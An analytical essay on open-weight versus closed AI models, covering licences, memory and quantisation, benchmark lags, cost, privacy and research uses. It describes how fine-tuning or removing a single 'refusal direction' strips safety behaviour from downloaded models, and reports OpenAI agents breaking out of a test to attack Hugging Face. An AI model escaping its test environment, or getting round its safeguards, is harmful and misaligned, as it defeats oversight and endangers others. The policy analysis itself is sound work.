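# Which AI models to release openly and which to keep closed: small models, frontier models and the case for a split

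## Open weights, closed models and the argument for a split

Companies that build large AI models have to decide whether to let the public download each one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lets people use them only through its apps and paid interfaces. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its best models for free. Google and OpenAI publish smaller models and keep their strongest ones closed. A public quarrel over whether that split is wise began in 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), a press digest summarising MIT Technology Review, names Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei as the main opponents. Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Amodei, head of Anthropic, wants more caution.

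### What a downloader gets

People download a model as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A language model cuts a text into short pieces, called tokens, and represents each as a list of numbers. The computer combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the weights, the software and enough memory can do this arithmetic and so run the model.

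Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than a laptop can hold in working memory. Other companies can host the model for people who can't run it themselves. Willison counted seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

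Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as legal questions with good answers, and runs a program that repeatedly compares the model's output with the examples and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to them. This is cheap compared with the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Developers use the same kind of procedure to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so someone who downloads the model can also use it to train the refusals away.

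A customer of a closed model sends text to someone else's computers and gets text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model, but on the developer's machines and terms. The developer can screen requests, close an account, and change or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open model can keep confidential data on their own computers, change the model as they like, study its internal workings, share copies and keep using the same version for years.

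The US government showed that models can be withdrawn when it forced Anthropic to take two of its strongest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline on security grounds in June 2026. Mehran Gul, a writer on technology policy, told Hindustan Times that Europeans had discovered they were "at best renters" of American technology (*The AI rationale is shifting, to cost and trust*, 2026).

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

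Claude is a closed model, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Moonshot AI uses that term in the *Kimi K3* model card. K3 is not open-source, because an open-source model also comes with its training code and training data (or full information about the data) under a free licence. NVIDIA's documentation for K3 lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

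OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does meet the stricter standard. Ai2 holds that open weights alone are not enough. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, which covers a 32-billion-weight version from December 2025, confirms that Ai2 released and documented the base model's data. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the family also comes with its training code, training logs and saved copies of the half-trained model. An outsider can therefore retrace how Ai2 made OLMo, which nobody outside Moonshot can do for K3.

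Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, asks for. People still call many of these models "open source" in conversation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the relevant category for misuse is the looser one, models with open weights, because a person needs only the weights to repurpose a model.

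Bengio and colleagues divide access into seven steps, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps, programming interfaces and fine-tuning as a service, to weights, data and code that anyone may use for anything. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, puts Nvidia's Nemotron models partway between open-weight and open-source because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data.

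Downloadable weights come with a contract, called a licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence lets anyone run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. But a business that sells access to language models must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". These conditions protect Moonshot's revenue. The licence's only requirement on misuse is that users obey the law.

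Other developers, including Meta, do write rules about use into their licences, but these rules are hard to enforce against someone who already has the file. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it, and Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms. A licence can restrain a law-abiding company, but it doesn't let the developer switch off the model when someone breaks the terms.

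### How the split came about

Early models were routinely released openly. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces this practice from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018.

- **2019:** OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, at first holding back the full model over worries about spam and offensive output, and publishing its weights nine months later.
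- **2020:** OpenAI kept the successor, GPT-3, closed.
- **2023:** Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models, and by July 2024 had reached a version with 405 billion of them.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of standard tests.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
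- **April 2026:** Meta kept its new Muse Spark closed, citing security according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026), though it has since gone back on that in part.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot published Kimi K3, which had scored close to the strongest models of Anthropic and OpenAI on popular tests, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported.

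The resulting pattern is partly geographical. RedMonk finds that American open-weight models tend to be small enough to run on local hardware, while Chinese ones tend to be much larger. Some of the American models are derived from closed ones. Google, for example, distilled its open Gemma from its closed Gemini, meaning that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. K3 does not fit the American pattern, and it shows that a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best general capability of the day, can be open.

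Developers also have commercial reasons to follow this pattern, so it doesn't prove that they accept the safety argument for it. RedMonk sees closure at least partly as a way of creating scarcity to sell, and a company that has spent billions on a model has reason to charge for it. Public positions are mixed too. In July 2026 OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that in the same month OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, argued that a world dominated by open weights could end in "a dystopian hellscape". Huang says the world needs both open and closed models.

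### The argument in five premises

The safety case for publishing small models and holding back the strongest has to work whatever the companies' motives are. It runs as follows.

1. Evaluators can sort models by capability, and small ones mostly fall on the safe side of the line.
2. Most of the benefits of openness come from models below the frontier.
3. A developer that publishes weights gives up controls it can never regain.
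4. At the frontier, that loss adds serious risk, which defenders cannot offset.
5. Developers can tell in advance on which side of the line a model falls, and will act on what they find.

Özcan and colleagues argue for something similar, a tiered system in which a developer releases a model openly only if there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They write that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

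Sorting models by capability means sorting them by the abilities that could do grave harm, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding someone through work on a pathogen. Size is a convenient proxy, since larger models are often more capable. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were about 400 times larger than others. It seems odd to apply one rule to all ten, though Özcan and colleagues concede that size has become an imperfect guide to capability.

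I think the deeper trouble is with the word "frontier".

A model that is behind the frontier can still be dangerous, because danger depends on what a model can do rather than how it compares with others. The models that trail the leaders also keep improving. RedMonk judges that open-weight models have already reached the level at which, in November 2025, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI became far more useful than their predecessors. Trailing models are therefore safe only while they lack dangerous capabilities, which could be true in the year a developer adopts a policy and false the year after.

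Whether most benefits come from lesser models depends on which benefits one counts. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a small model that runs on the phone. Researchers who want to study a model's internals, or a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines, can also often use a model well short of the best. But some supporters of open models, according to Lambert, are motivated by fear of concentrated power, which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers the clearest argument of all. A small model on a laptop does little to reduce anyone's control over the strongest systems, so people who care most about that control will reject the premise that most benefits come from lesser models.

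The least disputed point is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Hosting sites can delete a file, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined ones can still find copies elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version or cut off a user by closing an account. Gul's European "renters" would see this loss of control, which worries safety teams, as the whole attraction of open weights. Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control either, because they can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

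The main dispute is over what that loss does at the frontier. The premise is that publication makes possible harm that existing models and tools did not already allow (the marginal risk), and that defenders cannot offset this harm by using the same weights. An incident in July 2026 counts against the second claim. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This is only one incident, and a closed model with looser rules for vetted defenders might have done as well. Amodei denies that open weights help defenders in general.

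The last premise depends on what developers do as well as on the tests themselves. Because others can modify an open-weight model, testers must fine-tune it for harm and measure how capable it becomes. Bengio and colleagues recount that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its high capability thresholds. This shows that a developer can check a model before release, but not that every developer will. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open, and that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

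If all five premises hold, developers should publish the models below the line and keep the ones above it closed. Either recommendation can hold without the other. If small models are mostly safe and bring most of the benefits, developers have a reason to release them even if frontier models are also harmless. They also have a reason to keep a frontier model closed if publishing it adds grave and irreversible risk, whether or not small models are useful. Applying either reason to an actual model requires trustworthy tests and developers who abide by them.

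The alternatives to a split each reject a different part of the argument for it. People who would release every model openly expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers, or fear control by a few companies or governments more than misuse. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* leans toward this view, calling government restriction the greater risk. People who would keep more models closed doubt that small models will stay safe enough to release, or that developers will notice when one isn't. People who would delay open release accept that a new frontier model may be too dangerous to publish today, but expect the danger to fade once testers and defenders have had time to work with it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, which it withheld at first and later released.

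## What makes a model small, local or frontier

The argument for a split starts from the premise that small models are mostly safe. But people who call a model small may mean that it needs little memory, that it performs worse than the best models, or that it can't do much harm. These properties often go together, but a model can have one without the others, and only the last bears directly on whether the model is safe to publish.

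### How much memory a model needs

Developers often put the number of weights, which they also call parameters, into a model's name: a "30B" model has 30 billion. To estimate the memory it needs, multiply that number by the bytes each weight takes up. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a 30-billion-weight model needs about 60 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits, or half a byte, it needs 15. The same multiplication gives these figures for two Meta models and for Moonshot's Kimi K3:

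| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the 4-bit column. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4, probably because developers tend to keep some weights at higher precision. Running a model also takes memory for its intermediate results, which grow as the conversation gets longer.

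Quantisation moves a model from one column to the next by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software has to round. It typically splits the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest step on that scale. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes how Meta used this and other methods to shrink Glimmer from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, which lets it run on a single consumer graphics card.

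The rounding does little harm to performance. Meta reported "minimal to no degradation" on tasks where Glimmer acts as an agent, though it was judging its own product. In an outside check, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Quantisation can therefore let a model run on a cheaper class of hardware while keeping most of its abilities, including any dangerous ones.

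Large models often have a second size figure, the number of weights active for each token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights in total but only 42 billion active ones, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026). In a model of this type, many layers contain a large set of alternative blocks of weights, and a small component picks a few blocks for each token. The computer does arithmetic only with the chosen blocks, but the next token may use different ones, so all 816 billion weights have to stay in memory.

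Active weights affect speed because the machine has to read them from memory for every token. At 8 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open's active weights take up 42 GB. Apple's M5 Ultra chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second, which would allow at most about 28 tokens a second. If all 816 billion weights were active, the limit would be about 1.5.

Muse Spark Open is a hard case for anyone who wants to exempt "local" models. Meta describes it as the most capable American open-weight model at its release in October 2026 and the first model in its class to run on a desktop. That desktop is a pair of Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, which together can hold the 816 GB 8-bit version. Few households own such a setup, but a small company or a criminal group could buy one. By the arithmetic above, a 4-bit version would fit on one of the two machines, with about 100 GB to spare.

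People don't need to own the hardware to run a model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, and anyone with a budget can rent similar chips by the hour. Using a hosted version is cheaper still. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a simulated cyberattack in which GLM-5.2 processed 100 million tokens would cost about $46 at advertised prices. Memory determines who can run a model at home, offline and for the price of electricity, but it is a weak barrier to misuse by anyone willing to spend a little money.

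### How far open models trail closed ones

Another way to define a small or lesser model is by how far it trails the best models. Researchers usually express this distance as a lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152, with a margin of error from 148 to 159.

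*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, measured only cyber ability. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require a decade of experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps. It then matched each open-weight model with the closed model that had performed about as well. The open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

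AISI tested only cyber skills and warned readers not to draw inferences about other abilities from this result. It also cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that the closed models GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

CAISI used a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. It judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. A simpler comparison by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. All three groups examined GLM-5.2, so their results show how much the lag depends on the test:

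| Who measured | What they tested | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability (Intelligence Index) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability (own set of tests) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

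The two governments' institutes agreed on short cyber tasks, an encouraging sign that evaluators can sort models consistently when they test for the same thing. The estimates for general ability probably vary because some tests use public questions and others use private ones. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 got 91% right, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. If developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, a lag calculated from public tests will look too short.

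Later measurements fall in much the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, performed as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months. In the most recent count, on 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

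Open models can be only 93 days behind closed ones and still be much less capable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Intelligence Index and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The lag measures how long ago closed models passed the level open models have now reached, and it doesn't predict how long open models will take to reach 65. In June the best open model scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so the larger gap in November doesn't by itself show that open models fell further behind.

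The figures above all describe models too large for an ordinary computer. In its latest estimate for smaller models, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single top-end gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models of six to twelve months before. On the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion weights scored 53. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, just under eight months earlier, and the leader in August 2025, GPT-5, scored 69. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the lag may have changed since.

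### Whether the gap will widen

In *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert wrote that open models had always trailed closed ones by 6 to 18 months and that the gap was more likely to grow than to shrink. A growing gap would strengthen the case for a split, because defenders would have longer to prepare before everyone could download a model with a given ability.

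Lambert's main reason is that, he argues, distillation works less well for models that carry out long tasks. In distillation, which Google used to make Gemma from Gemini, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This can be done even when the strong model is closed. But models that carry out long tasks get much of their skill from practice in elaborate simulated environments, such as a software project with automatic checks, and closed developers can hide those environments more easily than they can hide answers.

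He adds that the next gains will come in fields such as law and health care, where the useful data isn't on the public web. Frontier progress also depends increasingly on accumulating many modest improvements, which favours organisations with a lot of money. Few companies have a commercial reason to spend billions on a model they give away.

Events in late 2026 lend this some support. Tom's Hardware reported that the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai had allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, up from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six. The projection is about Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, so an American company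 with plenty of chips could prove it wrong.

Others read the same year as proof that open models had caught up. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Intelligence Index. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

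Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026, though he didn't take the result seriously. When he did the same for 18 separate tests, the average lag held steady at just under five months, and he noted that much of the overall improvement had come from coding. Raschka was counting 93 days on the date Dborin's line was due to reach zero.

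The measurements support a lag of roughly three to seven months through 2026, with no clear trend. Lambert has good reasons for expecting the lag to grow, but he had also expected closed models to leap ahead during 2026 in ways that open models were unlikely to match, and a few months later K3 came close to the top of a general index. Even with a lag of nine months, anyone would eventually be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed model.

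### Why size and training compute are weak proxies for danger

Among models of the same generation, the smaller ones are usually weaker. In Epoch's index, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5 mini 146 and GPT-5 nano 141. But a rule based on a fixed number of weights goes out of date as small models improve. GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI released seven months after GPT-5, scores 146, the same as GPT-5 mini.

Over a longer period, a small model can overtake a much larger frontier model. Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, has 27 billion weights and fits on a gaming card once quantised. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, has 1.8 trillion, more than sixty times as many. On a test of graduate-level science where guessing would get 25% right, Gemma 3 scored 43% and GPT-4 scored 31%. Gemma 3 also did better on LMArena, a site where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers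 they prefer. A size limit set anywhere between the two models would have blocked GPT-4 and allowed Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 is the stronger model.

The choice of test matters too. Voters on LMArena also ranked Gemma slightly above GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, but GPT-4o did better on the science questions, with 49%. People liked Gemma's answers more than its knowledge warranted. An evaluator worried about a model helping someone with a pathogen should look at the science score rather than the votes, and also at tests that measure the danger more directly than either.

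Small models can improve without growing partly through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model. The small model cheaply gains some of the abilities that were expensive to develop in the large one. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion weights, scored 47% on the science test. Four months later DeepSeek published a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, and that version scored 62%. By May 2025 DeepSeek had trained a model with only 8 billion weights that scored 61%. Meta also used distillation for Muse Glimmer, which it trained on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models.

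Distillation is a form of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training to predict text. Another common post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, and the training adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Both methods can change what a model can do without changing its number of weights.

Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and uses each step to work out the next. The weights don't change, but the user pays for more tokens. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index only at its maximum setting. One step down, the top closed models all tie at 62. Tools also extend what a model can do. Lambert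 describes a modern AI system as weights combined with tools, such as search or a place to run code, and the software that connects them. An evaluator who tests a model without tools and with a short time limit may therefore underestimate what a determined user could do with the same weights.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a popular alternative to size, and some legal thresholds rely on it, but it fails in much the same way. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, about a quarter of what GPT-4 took, yet K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-4 scores 126. xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as K2.5 and scores 147. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, the two models would still differ widely in compute. Distillation makes compute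 totals even less informative, because the compute used to train the teacher normally isn't counted in the student's total.

These comparisons so far measure general ability, which can differ from dangerous ability. K3 came near the top of the Intelligence Index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at attacking computer systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, as a possible explanation. If that is right, distillation passes on general ability better than skill at breaking into systems.

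That mismatch made an open model less dangerous than its ranking implied, but a specialised model could be more dangerous than its ranking implies. Lambert notes that researchers already have methods for fine-tuning open models on one codebase until they match much bigger models there. Someone could presumably do the same with a dangerous skill. A low general score therefore offers little reassurance unless the developer also tests a fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

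Supporters of a split can fairly reply that small models have so far been catching up with abilities the public already had. Lambert mentions a discussion of whether the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 now outperforms the original ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without catastrophe, so a phone-sized model of similar ability is unlikely to cause one. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could watch for misuse and close accounts, but it is still a reason to treat most of today's very small models as safe to publish.

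The same reasoning weakens as small models reach more recent levels of ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

The closed models that worried AISI most, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026. If models that run on a gaming card still trailed the frontier by Epoch's six to twelve months, and if they gained cyber skill as easily as general ability, a model of that strength would run on a home computer between October 2026 and April 2027. The first condition rests on data from 2025, and K3's results give a reason to doubt the second. But a developer that promises to publish any model that fits on a gaming card cannot tell from the file size whether a model has reached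 that strength.

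## What open release gives, and how much of it needs a frontier model

The public loses little from keeping the strongest models closed if weaker open models already provide what people want from openness. Supporters of open weights say they bring lower prices, privacy, freedom to adapt a model, independence from suppliers, better research, more competition and a check on concentrated power. How many of these benefits would remain under a split depends partly on what counts as a weaker model. A model that runs on a phone and a trillion-parameter model a few months behind the leaders are both below the frontier, but useful for very different things.

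### Lower cost

Open-weight models are cheap largely because many companies can sell access to the same model. In 2025, sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and competed on price, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily prices and usage for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with test scores. The usage-weighted average price was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, a difference of 87%. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, yet they handled only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue.

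Nagle and Yue then simulated what would happen if buyers switched. For each of 14 weeks, they moved all usage of a closed model to an open rival if the rival had both a higher score and a lower price. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, for example, scored 75% on the science test against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at about a tenth of the price. In the median version of the simulation, spending fell by 71%. OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the market, but if the rest of the market behaved the same way, buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

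The simulation only switched buyers to open models that already existed, so the saving didn't require anyone to publish the leading closed models, which supports a split. But the replacements were large models, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion weights, and most of them need far more memory than a laptop has. Publishing only models that run on home computers would have given up much of the saving.

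The $24.8 billion is also better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Standard tests may miss qualities such as reliability, switching models takes work, and some buyers want an established supplier they can hold liable. Nagle and Yue list these reasons for staying with closed models but couldn't separate their effect from the effect of buyers not knowing the alternatives.

They also estimated that open models were already saving their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market, compared with using the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. Developers of closed models sell cheap small models too, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, so buyers can get much of the benefit of low prices without open weights.

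Buyers have since moved towards open models. In *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, Marchandon cited figures from the consultancy Capgemini showing that open-weight models handled 72% of OpenRouter's traffic and received 27% of the spending in September 2026. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, so its figures probably overstate the shift. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies.

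Whether this work needs a frontier model depends on the job. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. When they ranked tokens by the capability of the model that handled them, even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the best available. People used models close to the frontier for programming, but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, companies that sell access to both kinds of model.

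Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, made a similar point at a conference in Helsinki. According to Inc. Russia, he said most companies don't need a flagship model to classify documents or handle customer requests, and recommended using a strong model for planning and cheaper ones for most of the work. His company stands to gain from this advice, but the usage data are consistent with it.

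The premise that most benefits come from lesser models looks right if one counts requests, but spending data make it look doubtful. In September 2026 closed models handled 28% of OpenRouter's traffic and received 73% of the spending, or about seven times as much per token as open models. Some of that difference is profit margin, but customers who could easily have switched still chose to pay it, presumably because they thought the closed models were worth more for some tasks.

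Some of the cheap alternatives are themselves frontier models. *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, cites a test in which Bloomberg and the evaluation company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. The two best were Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. This is a single task, but a rule against openly releasing frontier models would have kept Kimi K3 closed.

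### Privacy, adaptation and independence

If a hospital runs a model on its own computers, its patients' records never leave the building. A closed provider can promise not to read or keep what customers send, but customers have to trust it. Ben Brooks, a policy researcher, calls such promises "parchment guarantees" in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Falconer writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (2026) that companies in health care, law and finance often can't send data to an outside service. Falconer works for a software vendor, but Kulp also found that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries.

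Open weights protect data only if the user controls the hardware. A company that rents an open model from a host has to send it their data. In autumn 2026 Fireworks, one such host, disclosed two security incidents in which attackers obtained customer data, and Inc. Russia names Uber and Notion among those affected.

Privacy therefore favours small models, which more people can run themselves. So do speed and reliability. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for data to travel to a data centre and back, and has to keep working if the connection fails.

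Local models are also becoming more efficient. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports tests of more than 20 of them on over a million real queries. Accuracy per unit of electrical power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 because both models and chips improved. A split still hurts people who need both frontier ability and complete privacy, but for everyone else, private local use is the benefit that small models deliver best.

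Fine-tuning also works well on models below the frontier, since it can make a modest model good at one job. It costs less on a small model, which has fewer weights to adjust. According to Brooks, by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of the French company Mistral's models.

These counts measure how many people experiment, but not how many of the results are useful. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their study, and they suspect that fine-tuning and the spread of knowledge could be worth more than the savings they measured. Better evidence is scarce. Frank claims in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that start-ups building on open models produce specialised systems that vastly outperform general tools, but he supports this mostly with anecdotes, such as one about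 Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money.

Independence matters because a supplier can raise its prices, change how a model behaves or lose permission to offer it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. DSHR's Blog describes depending on a supplier as handing someone else a "kill-switch" for your business. Many businesses are exposed to this risk. In mid-2025, about half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on a single model for more than 90% of their usage.

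A downloaded copy makes a company independent only if the model can do the company's work. A translation service could probably move to an open model well behind the frontier and lose little. A software company whose programmers rely on one of the best models would need an open model close to the frontier. A download also doesn't entitle anyone to the next version. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, people who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but they had to wait until August for Meta's next open model.

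### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders can question a closed model, but they can't observe or change its internal calculations. Andy Arditi and colleagues did both with open-weight models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of why chat models refuse harmful requests.

When a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Arditi and colleagues fed harmful and harmless requests to thirteen open-weight chat models, averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Removing this pattern at every layer made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. So the refusal that developers had trained into these models depended on a single direction, which an outsider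 could remove.

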